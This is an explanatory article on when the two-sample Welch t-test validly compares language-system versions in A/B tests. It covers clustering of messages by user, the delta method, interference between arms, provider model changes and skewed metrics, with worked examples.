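# When the two-sample t-test is valid for comparing language systems in A/B tests

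## A/B tests, the two-sample t-test and the kinds of metric

An A/B test compares two versions of a product on its real users. The company randomly assigns each user a version, records each user's results, and uses a statistical test to help judge whether the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would produce. Web companies chose page layouts and search settings this way long before they had chatbots, and companies that run assistants, translators and other language systems now use A/B tests to choose between models, prompts and settings.

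The usual test is the two-sample t-test, which tests whether two independent groups have the same mean. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, calls it the most commonly used method for assessing the effect of a change. William Sealy Gosset, who worked on small-sample problems at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, published the original version in 1908 under the pen name Student, and Bernard Lewis Welch adapted it in 1947 to groups with unequal variances. The calculation has hardly changed since, but a team comparing two chatbots can now have another language model grade every reply and run the t-test on the grades. The bigger problem with these grades is what they measure, although people tend to worry that they are not normally distributed.

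### Random assignment and the treatment effect

A company has written a new prompt for its customer-support assistant. The current version of the assistant is the control, and the version with the new prompt is the treatment. Each version is an arm of the experiment. During the trial, 20,000 users have one conversation each, and a random number generator assigns 10,000 of them to each arm. The user is therefore the randomization unit, the thing assigned at random. The company counts a conversation as resolved if the user does not come back to support with the same problem. Suppose the true resolution rate is 63% under control and 65% under treatment. The company does not know these rates and runs the experiment to estimate the difference between them.

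Each user has two potential outcomes: what would happen with the old prompt and what would happen with the new one. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) bases its account of experiments on potential outcomes. The effect of the new prompt on one user is the difference between that user's two outcomes, which cannot be observed because each user gets only one version. The average of these differences over all users, called the average treatment effect, can be estimated. In the example it is 2 percentage points.

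Random assignment makes the difference between the two arm averages an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. Athey and Imbens follow an argument by the statistician Jerzy Neyman that treats every user's two potential outcomes as fixed, so that only the assignment of users to versions is random. Each arm is then a random sample of the same 20,000 users, and its expected average is the average that all 20,000 would have had with that arm's prompt. If the company had let users opt in to the new version instead, the treatment arm might have filled up with patient, technically confident people whose problems were easier to solve, and the difference would have mixed the effect of their traits with the effect of the prompt.

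This argument does not depend on the shape of the data, so it holds for a yes/no outcome, minutes, dollars or a grade from another model. If the outcome is a grade, the difference between the arms is an unbiased estimate of the effect on grades, but it does not show whether users are better off.

The argument requires that one user's assignment not affect other users' outcomes. The standard counterexample is vaccination, where vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours. The same problem can arise at a support desk. If both arms pass their hard cases to the same human staff, a treatment that resolves more conversations also shortens the queue for control users, which shrinks the measured difference between the arms.

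### Welch's statistic and Student's

The t statistic is the observed difference in means divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one run of the experiment to the next. In Welch's version, with x̄ for an arm's mean, s² for its sample variance and n for its number of users, and with control as arm 1 and treatment as arm 2, it is

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The square root in the denominator is the standard error of the difference.

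For a yes/no metric, coded 1 for a resolved conversation and 0 for an unresolved one, the mean is the resolution rate p, and the variance is p(1 − p), apart from a correction too small to matter here. Suppose the observed rates exactly match the true rates, with 6,300 resolved conversations in control and 6,500 in treatment. The variances are 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.2331 and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Dividing each by 10,000, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0068. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by this standard error gives a t of about 2.95.

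Student's version also assumes that both arms have the same variance, which it estimates by pooling the two samples. When the arms are the same size, pooling doesn't change the statistic, so Student's t in the support example is also 2.95. The two versions give different statistics when the arms differ in both size and variance. Suppose the metric is minutes until the conversation ends, and the true means are equal. The control arm has 9,000 users with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the treatment arm has 1,000 users with a standard deviation of 20. Welch's standard error is 0.64 minutes, which is correct. Student's is 0.38, because pooling gives more weight to the larger control arm, whose times vary less. A team using Student's version would then find a significant difference in about 25% of experiments in which there is none, rather than the usual target of 5%.

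Uneven splits like this one are common. Platforms often give a new or risky version fewer users to limit the damage if it is bad, as Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Normality*, a study by academics and engineers at ByteDance. Welch's version loses practically no power when the variances are equal, so there is no point in checking the variances before choosing a test. From here on, "t-test" means Welch's.

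Neyman's exact variance for the difference in means has a third term, which subtracts the variance of the individual treatment effects divided by the total number of users. Analysts can't estimate that term because they never see both outcomes for the same user, so they drop it, which leaves the quantity under the square root in Welch's formula. Dropping it makes the test cautious. For example, if the new prompt changed 10% of all conversations from unresolved to resolved and 8% from resolved to unresolved, the correct standard error for the effect on these particular 20,000 users would be 0.0061, while Welch's formula gives 0.0068. If the company treats the 20,000 as a sample of its future customers, as it probably should, 0.0068 is correct.

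### The p-value, the confidence interval and power

The null hypothesis of the t-test is that the two arms have the same mean, so it can hold even when the treatment changes many individual outcomes. For example, a new prompt that turns 500 failed conversations into successes and 500 successful ones into failures leaves the success rate unchanged.

The p-value is the probability of getting a t statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation were true. With 10,000 users per arm, the t statistic follows the standard normal distribution almost exactly under the null, and a value beyond 2.95 in either direction has a probability of about 0.003. By convention, the team fixes a cutoff before the experiment, nearly always 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p falls below it. The cutoff is also the test's intended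 false positive rate, so the test should report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. Gong and colleagues point out that the direction matters to a company. When p is small, the company launches the new version if t is positive and keeps the old one if t is negative. The 5% should therefore split evenly, so that a new version with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement.

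People often misread a p-value of 0.003 as a 0.3% chance that the new prompt makes no difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found this misreading and related ones in every group. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability that it is true. Calculating that probability would also require knowing how often new versions really are better. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new versions at a company are real improvements and the other 900 change nothing. If its tests catch 80% of the real improvements, they will find 80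 of them. If each test also has a false positive rate of 5%, half of it in favour of the new version, they will find about 22 false winners, which is 2.5% of 900. More than a fifth of the declared winners would then make no difference.

The confidence interval is calculated from the same estimate and standard error as the p-value, but it also shows how large the effect might be. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 2 points plus or minus 1.3, or from 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain it as the range of effect sizes that the test would not reject at the 5% level. Zero lies outside the interval, which is equivalent to p being below 0.05. Across many valid experiments, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that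 any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. If the new prompt costs more to run and needs a gain of at least 1 point to pay for itself, the company has strong evidence that the prompt helps but weaker evidence that it is worth the money.

Power is the probability that the test detects an effect that really exists. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the standard rule of thumb for 80% power at the 5% level, n ≈ 16σ²/δ² users per arm, where σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect. For the support assistant, σ² is about 0.23 and δ is 0.02, so the team needs about 9,200 users per arm. With 10,000, the power is about 84%, so roughly one run in six would miss the effect. Power falls quickly for smaller effects because δ is squared in the formula. If the new prompt had raised the rate from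 63% to 64%, the same experiment would have detected the change less than a third of the time, and the company would have needed about 36,000 users per arm for 80% power. A p-value above 0.05 in an experiment that small is therefore poor evidence that the rate did not change.

### Yes/no metrics and the two-proportion z-test

Textbooks offer the two-proportion z-test for yes/no data such as resolution rate, but at this scale the t-test gives practically the same result. The null hypothesis is that both arms have the same rate, so the z-test estimates that rate by pooling them, which here gives 12,800 resolved conversations out of 20,000, or 64%. Its standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 × 2/10,000) = 0.00679, the same as Welch's to three significant figures. The z statistic is 2.946 and Welch's t is 2.947, and both give p = 0.0032.

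The z-test and Welch's test agree because their standard errors are nearly equal. When the arms have equal size n, the square of the z-test's standard error is larger by exactly (p₁ − p₂)²/2n, leaving aside the small correction mentioned earlier. With a gap of 2 points, this is a relative difference of about one part in 2,300. Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the two-by-two table of counts is the square of the z statistic, so it gives the same p-value as the z-test.

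The t-test works on a column of zeros and ones, even though such data are far from normal, because it needs only the t statistic to be nearly normal, and that statistic is built from averages over thousands of users. The central limit theorem states that averages of many independent values approach a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual values, provided their variance is finite. The number of values needed depends on how skewed the data are. For a rate near 64%, a few dozen users give a fairly good approximation. For an event that happens to one user in 50,000, the support company's 20,000 users would be far too few.

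### Three kinds of metric

A behavioural metric records what users do. The resolution rate is one, since it depends on whether people contact support again. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs*, a guide by the company's experimentation team to testing features built on large language models, lists others: how often users accept suggested text, how much of it remains in the document some time later, how many users return to the feature, and how many click thumbs up or thumbs down. Behavioural metrics are close to what a company wants, but they can be sparse. The Microsoft team warns that few users click the thumbs, and that those who do are not representative of all users.

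A rule-based metric is the output of a fixed formula. Examples include length in tokens (pieces of words, about four characters each in English), the delay before the first token appears, exact match with a known correct answer, and checks that a reply contains valid code or no forbidden words. Another is BLEU, an older translation score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. These metrics are convenient because the same input always gets the same score. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* reports that when a language model does the grading, identical inputs can get different scores on different runs.

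A model-based metric is the output of a learned model. The best-known kind is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one response an absolute score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same question. In reference-guided scoring, it also sees a reference answer. Pointwise scoring fits an ordinary A/B test best because each user talks to only one version, so there is no second reply to the same message to compare, and because live customers do not supply reference answers.

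The instructions to such a judge can be very specific. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes how Airbnb teams evaluate their language features and gives a simplified rubric for short explanations of rental listings. The judge returns 1 if the text reads cleanly and 0 if it has any of a list of faults, such as ending in an exclamation mark or calling a pool an "aquatic recreation area". A metric like this is yes/no, like the resolution rate, so the t-test is computed the same way.

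Other model-based metrics do not use a prompted judge. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a new translation would get. BERTScore compares a text with a reference by matching a language model's internal representations of their words. Classifiers are a third kind, and Pinterest uses one in live experiments. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, trained a language model on about 2.6 million human labels to rate how well a search result fits a query on a five-point scale. The model labels the top 25 results for each query in the experiment, and the page's score is an average of these labels that gives the most weight to the highest positions. The model's label matches the human one exactly in 73.7% of cases and is within one point of it in 91.7%.

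Pinterest's model labels 150,000 query–result pairs in half an hour on one graphics processor. The smallest change in relevance that an experiment can reliably detect has fallen from 1.3–1.5% with human labels to 0.25% or less with the model's. Most of that gain came from better sampling of queries, which the model's labels made practical. Wang and colleagues still use human labels for experiments that change the relevance ranking model, to avoid potential bias.

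The support company could measure all three kinds of metric in the same experiment. It has the repeat contacts, it can count the tokens in each reply, and it can have an LLM judge read each transcript and grade it pass or fail on whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. If the judge passed 63% of control conversations and 65% of treatment conversations, the t-test would give the same t-statistic of 2.95 and p-value of 0.003 as before, because the formula treats a one from the judge the same way as a one from the contact log.

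### What the test takes for granted

Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it, including those nobody wrote down. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, is false. For an A/B test of a language system, four assumptions matter most.

1. The units are independent of each other. This fails when a company randomizes users but analyses messages, since messages from one user resemble each other, a problem for the section on independent observations.
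2. Under the null hypothesis, the t statistic has a distribution close to the textbook one. This fails when a handful of extreme users dominate the average, as happens with the skewed metrics and rare events of the section after that.
3. The mean is the quantity the team cares about. This fails when the complaint is about the slowest 5% of replies, which belongs with ordinal ratings, corpus scores and percentiles.
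4. The score means the same thing in both arms. This fails when, for instance, a judge favours long replies and only the treatment writes them, which is the central case under errors in model-based metrics.

Companies can check some of this with A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version, so any significant difference is a false positive. Analysing correlated messages as if they came from separate users will produce too many significant results in these tests, and a badly skewed metric often will too. A/A tests can't reveal a judge's bias toward one version's style, because they don't compare different versions.

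## Independent observations: users, messages and random outputs

Welch's formula divides each arm's variance by n, which must be the number of independent observations. In the support trial, n was the number of users because each user had one conversation with one result. Chat products usually produce more data per user. If each user sends ten messages and an LLM judge marks every reply as good or bad, 10,000 users per arm produce 100,000 marks per arm, and a team might run the t-test on all of them. The user is then still the randomization unit, but the message is the analysis unit, the level at which the team computes the metric. This mismatch is common: most user-randomized experiments on Microsoft's platform include page-level metrics as well as user-level ones, according to *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018).

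### Why ten messages are not ten observations

Replies to the same user tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a customer who asks clear questions about ordinary bills might get good replies nearly every time, while one who has an unusual account and writes in fragments might get mostly replies that miss the point. An early mistake can also spoil the rest of a conversation. A user's tenth message therefore adds less information than a new user's first message.

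The intra-user correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the scores of one user are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users, so it is 0 when messages from one user are no more alike than messages from strangers, and 1 when all of a user's scores are identical. Suppose that each score has variance V and that every user sends m messages. The sum of a user's scores then has a variance made up of m variances, each equal to V, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV:

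mV + m(m − 1)ρV = mV × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the user's average score, which is V/m times the expression in square brackets. If the messages were independent, the variance would be V/m. The bracketed expression, called the design effect, is the ratio of the true variance to the variance a message-level t-test assumes.

With 10 messages per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If 64% of replies are good, this correlation means that users' success rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The message-level t-test calculates a standard error of 0.21 points for the difference between the arms, but the correct figure is 0.41, larger by a factor of √3.7, or 1.92. A t statistic reported as 1.96 should therefore be 1.02. When the arms don't differ, chance produces a correct t statistic at least 1.02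 from zero in about 31% of experiments, so a team aiming for 5% false positives gets about six times as many.

Even a low correlation between a user's messages can inflate the false positive rate if users write a lot. With 50 messages per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the false positive rate is about 29%. Extra messages per user also can't make up for having too few users. At a correlation of 0.3, ten messages from one user provide as much information as 2.7 independent messages, and a thousand provide only as much as 3.3.

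The same problem affects offline benchmarks that ask several questions about one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports scores for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error that allows for the grouping was 1.34, about three times the naive 0.44. On RACE-H, where each passage has only three or four questions, it was just 10% larger than the naive one.

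### One value per user

The simplest remedy is to average each user's scores and run the standard t-test on these averages, which are independent, with 10,000 per arm. The test does not require an estimate of ρ, because correlation between a user's messages increases the spread of the user averages, and their sample variance already includes that increase.

A company should aggregate its data to the unit it randomized. A firm that sells its assistant to businesses may have to give all the employees of a client the same version. The client is then the randomization unit, and averaging by employee would leave the observations dependent. The randomization unit also cannot be smaller than the unit of analysis. If a company analyzed conversations but assigned each message to a version at random, most conversations would contain replies from both versions, and a resolved conversation could not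 be attributed to either.

### The message-level ratio and the delta method

A team may prefer to measure the share of all replies that were good. This is a ratio metric, the number of good replies divided by the number of messages. Its estimate is the same as in the naive message-level analysis, and only the standard error needs correcting. The usual correction is the delta method, which approximates the variance of a function of averages by treating the function as linear near the true values.

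Let Nᵢ be the number of messages user i sends and Sᵢ the number of good replies that user gets. An arm has K users, and N̄ and S̄ are the averages of Nᵢ and Sᵢ over those users.

1. Dividing both totals by K turns the metric into S̄/N̄. Replies within a user are correlated, but the pairs (Sᵢ, Nᵢ) are independent from one user to the next, so S̄ and N̄ are ordinary averages of independent values.
2. With many users, both averages are close to their true means, μ_S and μ_N. Let R = μ_S/μ_N be the true ratio. The straight-line approximation is S̄/N̄ − R ≈ (S̄ − μ_S)/μ_N − R(N̄ − μ_N)/μ_N.
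3. Because μ_S = Rμ_N, the true means cancel, leaving (S̄ − RN̄)/μ_N. This is the average over users of Sᵢ − RNᵢ, divided by μ_N.
4. The variance of an average of K independent values is their variance divided by K, so

Var(S̄/N̄) ≈ (σ_S² − 2Rσ_SN + R²σ_N²) / (Kμ_N²)

where σ_S² and σ_N² are the variances of Sᵢ and Nᵢ across users and σ_SN is their covariance. The team computes this for each arm from the sample values, adds the two results and takes the square root to get the standard error for the t statistic. If every user sends exactly m messages, σ_N² and σ_SN are zero and the formula gives the variance of the user averages, which is the design-effect result again.

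The quantity Sᵢ − RNᵢ is the number of good replies a user got beyond what the overall rate predicts. The table shows it for five users from a toy example by Zhou and colleagues, with sessions treated as messages and conversions as good replies. The overall rate is 13 out of 21, or 0.619.

| User | Messages | Good replies | Share good | Good replies minus 0.619 × messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.38 |
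| B | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.14 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 20% | −2.10 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0% | −1.24 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.81 |

The last column has a variance of 2.66. Dividing this by the square of the average message count, 4.2², and then by the 5 users gives 0.030, so the standard error is 0.17. Treating the 21 messages as independent would give a standard error of 0.11. Five users are far too few for the approximation, but the calculation is the same with more users.

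Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 users whose activity and success rates varied widely. The metric's true standard deviation was 0.00895. The delta method's estimates averaged 0.00908, while the naive formula's averaged 0.00522. An underestimate that large would produce false positives in about a quarter of experiments.

Economists usually handle the same problem with a regression. They regress the message scores on an indicator for the treatment arm and take the residuals, which are the scores minus their arm's average. For each arm, they add up the residuals within each user, square these sums, add the squares and divide by the square of the arm's number of messages. Adding the results for the two arms gives the cluster-robust variance. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021), in *The Equivalence of the Delta Method and the Cluster-Robust Variance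 Estimator*, proved that it is identical to the delta-method variance. The two match because each user's summed residuals are the values in the table's last column. They can differ only if the software divides by K − 1 for one and K for the other when it computes the sample variances, which is trivial with thousands of users. A team can use whichever method its software offers.

Some platforms compute one value per user and run an ordinary test on those values. The value is the user's numerator minus c times the user's denominator, where c is the control arm's ratio. Baweja, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) describe this approach at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, in *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments*. They used it in a method that also adjusts for users' earlier behaviour. Three variants had false positive rates between 4.3% and 5.2% on 220 pairs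 of identical arms.

Sample-size planning also has to account for the correlation. The rule of thumb 16σ²/δ² still works with σ² replaced by K times the delta-method variance, and it then gives the number of users. For the five-user example, Zhou and colleagues calculate that detecting a 5-point gain takes about 3,986 sessions per arm, compared with 1,440 if sessions were independent. In one case at Apple, a test planned for one week using the standard formula needed four.

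### How much heavy users count

Averaging by user gives every user the same weight. Jin and Ba (2022) point out in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* that the message-level ratio weights users in proportion to how much they write. In the 2018 simulation, a sixth of the users produced about 61% of the observations and succeeded 80% of the time, while the lightest users succeeded 30% of the time. The success rate over all observations was 66.7%, but averaging by user gave about 48%.

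The two metrics can differ on which arm is better. Suppose 9,000 of an arm's 10,000 users send 2 messages each and the other 1,000 send 42 each, so the heavy users write 70% of the messages. The new prompt raises the share of good replies by 4 percentage points for light users and lowers it by 4 for heavy users. The average by user goes up by 3.2 points and the message-level ratio goes down by 1.6. Both figures are correct. If the company wants to know how a typical customer fares, it should average by user. If it earns or loses money on each message, the ratio is more relevant. When the signs differ, separate results for heavy and light users will be more useful than either average.

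Users who send no messages have no average. Excluding them is harmless if the treatment cannot affect who sends messages. A new welcome screen could affect this, and the remaining users in the two arms would then not be comparable.

The ratio has a related weakness when the treatment changes how much people write. Suppose 80 of every 100 control users send 5 messages each and get 90% good replies, while 20 frustrated users send 10 each and get 40%. The ratio is 440 good replies out of 600, or 73%. The new version gives the frustrated users such curt replies that they give up after 2 messages, and only 20% of those messages get a good reply. The ratio rises to 368 out of 440, or 84%, although nobody is better off. Jin and Ba advise testing the denominator as a separate metric and, if it has moved, studying the numerator and denominator separately. Here messages per user fall from 6.0 to 4.4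 and good replies per user from 4.4 to 3.7, so the company would see a problem.

### Random outputs within an arm

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and some sellers of experimentation software conclude that ordinary A/B tests no longer work for AI features. According to GrowthBook's *Why traditional A/B testing breaks down for AI products*, the statistics assume that everyone in an arm gets the same experience, whereas a version of an AI product is a distribution of possible outputs. GrowthBook adds that a negative result becomes ambiguous, because the treatment group may just have received a run of poor responses.

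The formal basis for this worry is the stable unit treatment value assumption, which *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains for epidemiologists. Its first part rules out hidden versions of a treatment that affect the same person differently, and its second rules out effects of one person's treatment on another person. Random outputs appear to violate the first part, since the same user could get a good or bad reply to the same prompt.

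The violation disappears once the treatment is defined as the whole system, meaning the model, the prompt and the settings. If the company had drawn all the random numbers for every user, under both prompts, before the trial, each user would have exactly one outcome with each prompt, as in Neyman's argument, and random assignment would give an unbiased estimate. The same holds when the company draws them during the conversation. The t-test then estimates the effect averaged over the outputs the system produces, which is also what customers will get after the launch. GrowthBook itself ends up asking whether one distribution of outputs did better than the other in aggregate, and a difference in means answers that.

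A run of unlucky outputs or difficult customers can make a good version lose. The standard error already allows for both, because the sample variance includes every source of variation between users. Random outputs therefore make the estimate noisier, but they don't bias it, and the false positive rate stays at 5%.

Miller splits the variance into two parts, which shows how much of the noise a team could remove. A score is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts, plus a random deviation for the particular attempt. If the team generates K answers to each question and averages their scores, the variance of the result is

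(variance between questions) + (average variance between attempts) / K

Averaging K scores per question shrinks only the part of the variance due to random attempts. Suppose scores are 0 or 1 and the chance of a good answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The average of the K scores counts as one observation, and treating the scores as K separate observations would bring back the clustering error.

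Repeated sampling works well offline but only partly in a live test. A user sees one reply, so a company cannot regenerate a resolved conversation. It can have the judge grade the same reply several times, but this reduces only the judge's randomness. It can also generate extra replies to each user's opening message and grade them without showing them to anyone. It can't do the same for later messages, because what a user writes next depends on the reply they saw.

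Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is a poor way to reduce the noise. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always succeeds on questions where it had a better-than-even chance and always fails on the rest. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, so the total for a single answer does not change, and averaging repeated answers to the same question no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, in which case the company is not testing the product it plans to launch. Some models no longer let users set the temperature, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Log probabilities, the numbers from which a model samples its words, also fluctuate between identical requests on commercial services, partly because a server processes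 each request in a batch with others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recorded this over two weeks by repeatedly sending GPT-4.1 the letter "x".

The randomness averages out only if different users get separate draws. If the support company stores one generated answer to "How do I reset my password?" and shows it to 2,000 users, a bad answer affects all of them. Those users then form a cluster, as one user's messages do, and a user-level t-test understates the variance.

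### When one arm affects the other

Interference between users is more serious because it biases the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. In the earlier support desk example, both arms pass hard cases to the same staff. In tests of language products, the arms also share several other resources.

One of them is the limit on how much a company may use a model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes monthly spending caps for organizations and projects, after which requests fail with an error. Suppose the control uses one unit of computing per user, the treatment uses two because it writes longer answers, and the limit is 1.4 units per user. In an evenly split test, average demand is 1.5 units, so about 7% of requests fail in both arms and the test shows no difference. Yet 30% of requests would fail if the company launched the treatment for everyone, and none would if it kept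 the control. Giving each arm its own project, with a limit in proportion to its traffic, would reveal the problem during the test.

Shared caches are a subtler case. Providers store the processed form of a prompt to make repeated requests faster and cheaper, and delete it after a period of inactivity, as Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A treatment with 5% of the traffic may use its system prompt so rarely that the cache often drops it. The treatment then looks slower and more expensive than it would be at full scale. Giving the arms equal traffic removes most of this difference. The arms should never share a cache of finished replies, because control users would then receive some of the treatment's answers.

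A test tends to exaggerate effects when both arms draw on the same limited stock. For example, a travel assistant might serve a town with 100 free rooms that would all sell with either version. If the new version is more persuasive, its users may book 60 rooms and the control users 40. The test then shows a 50% gain in bookings, although switching to the new version would not increase total sales. Companies can reduce this bias by randomizing whole markets or by splitting the stock or budget between the arms.

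The arms can also affect each other through training data. Many systems keep learning from user feedback during an experiment, and if both arms train on everyone's feedback, each benefits from data the other collected. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and found evidence of it in a large recommender system. The company randomized whole countries, and the treatment promoted recently published content. Control countries engaged more with the promoted content when their past viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries, although their own algorithm had not changed.

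The bias can reverse the result. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses algorithms that learn which option users like best. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far, so on its own it can get stuck on a poor one and lose more with every round. When it shares data with an algorithm that also tries other options, it learns from those trials without bearing their losses. Its total loss then stays below a fixed amount, and it beats the exploring algorithm, even though it would do much worse alone. Sharing data does not reverse the ranking if the weaker algorithm's fault is exploring too much.

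For a chatbot, the simplest protection is to freeze both versions during the test, but the result then won't measure how well each version learns. Training each arm only on its own users' feedback keeps the learning but gives each model less data. Brennan and colleagues warn that this can hurt the smaller arm more. One fix is to make the arms equal in size and leave the remaining users out of the analysis. Li and colleagues also suggest an easy check. As the company moves more users to the apparent winner, the average result over all users should improve. If it gets worse, the test probably picked the wrong version.

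### When the model changes during the test

GrowthBook is right that the distribution of outputs may change. Providers can replace a model while companies are renting it. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new version on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, the auto-updated names for Gemini models also switch to each new stable release.

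Fixed names are safer, but the service behind one can still change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. None were on OpenAI's 19 services. The average rate was 0.86 changes per service per year, or about a 3% chance of a change during a two-week test. The true rate may be higher, because they counted only large, abrupt shifts.

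Faults in a provider's servers can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users heavily and others not at all. A message-level analysis would have understated the resulting noise, which a user-level analysis would have included.

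The effect of a model change during the test depends on which arms it reaches. If both arms use the same model and differ only in their prompts, they change together and the comparison remains fair on every day of the test, but the result mixes two effects. Suppose the new prompt gains 3 points with the old model and loses 1 point with the new one. If the switch comes halfway through, the test will show a gain of about 1 point, but the company would be launching a prompt that now loses 1 point. If the arms use different models and only one of them changes, part of the result describes a model that no longer exists, so the company should restart the test.

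A change that affects both arms equally can still create a false effect if the split between them changes too. Suppose 10,000 new users arrive each week, and the company assigns 10% of them to the treatment in the first week and 50% in the second. The provider improves the model between the two weeks, which raises the resolution rate from 60% to 70% in both arms. Over the two weeks, the rate is 68.3% for the treatment and 63.6% for the control. This false gain of 4.8 points appears because most treatment users arrived after the improvement. Comparing the arms within each week and then averaging the differences gives the correct answer, zero.

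Teams can limit these problems by requesting a fixed model version, recording the version that produced each reply, and plotting the difference between the arms by day. Where a provider returns log probabilities, the one-token check that Chauvin and colleagues used costs about 14 cents a year per model if run hourly at GPT-4.1 prices. Teams should also record their own releases. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes in the product around the model, each of which reached different users on different dates. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. If an LLM judge produces the metric, its version should be fixed too, because a change in the judge changes the scores even when the replies stay the same.

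## Skewed metrics, rare events and early stopping

The p-value can be wrong even when each user contributes one value and the standard error is correct. The support company's t of 2.95 gives p = 0.003 only if t follows the standard normal distribution when the arms do not differ. This assumption can fail when a few extreme users dominate a metric or when the metric counts very rare events. It fails for every metric if the team checks daily and stops at the first significant result, or runs many tests and keeps the best.

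### The average, not the raw data

With large samples, the t-test does not need judge scores to be normally distributed, because the central limit theorem makes their average approximately normal. A normality test on the raw scores from 10,000 users will reject nearly every metric, including those for which the t-test works almost perfectly.

According to *Chapter 8 Statistical Analysis of A/B Tests*, part of an online textbook, the theorem's requirement of a finite variance is rarely a problem because most metrics have natural limits and analysts can cap the rest. The number of users needed depends mainly on the skewness of the data, which is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large differences, so a few very high values make the skewness large and positive. For a yes/no metric with rate p, the skewness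 is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and moves further from zero as the rate nears 0 or 100%.

### The 355 rule

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, recommend at least 355 × skewness² users per arm. With that many users, a 95% confidence interval for the arm's mean should miss the true mean on each side 2% to 3% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. They advise using the rule only when the skewness is above 1 or below −1, since milder cases need few users. The table applies the rule to metrics a chatbot team might use and to two from Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

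| Metric | Skewness | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge pass rate of 65% | −0.6 | 140 |
| Judge ratings from 1 to 5, averaging 4 | −1.1 | 460 |
| Sessions per user (Bing) | 3.6 | 4,700 |
| Judge pass rate of 99% | −9.8 | 34,000 |
| Revenue per user (Bing) | 17.9 | 114,000 |
| Token cost or conversation length | 20 | 142,000 |
| Harmful output in 1 of 10,000 responses | 100 | 3.5 million |

The ratings in the second row are 5% ones, 5% twos, 15% threes, 35% fours and 40% fives. The skewness of 20 for token cost is an illustration, and a team should calculate its own from past data. The last row assumes one response per user.

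The t-test works well for model-based metrics because their scores are bounded, which limits how extreme any one user's score can be. Token bills have no such limit, and one user can easily run up 400 times the typical bill. The normal approximation is a problem for a judge metric only when nearly every response gets the same score, as with the 99% pass rate. Most judge metrics need far more users for adequate power than for the normal approximation to hold. The support company needs about 9,200 users per arm to detect a 2-point gain, but only 140 for the normal approximation.

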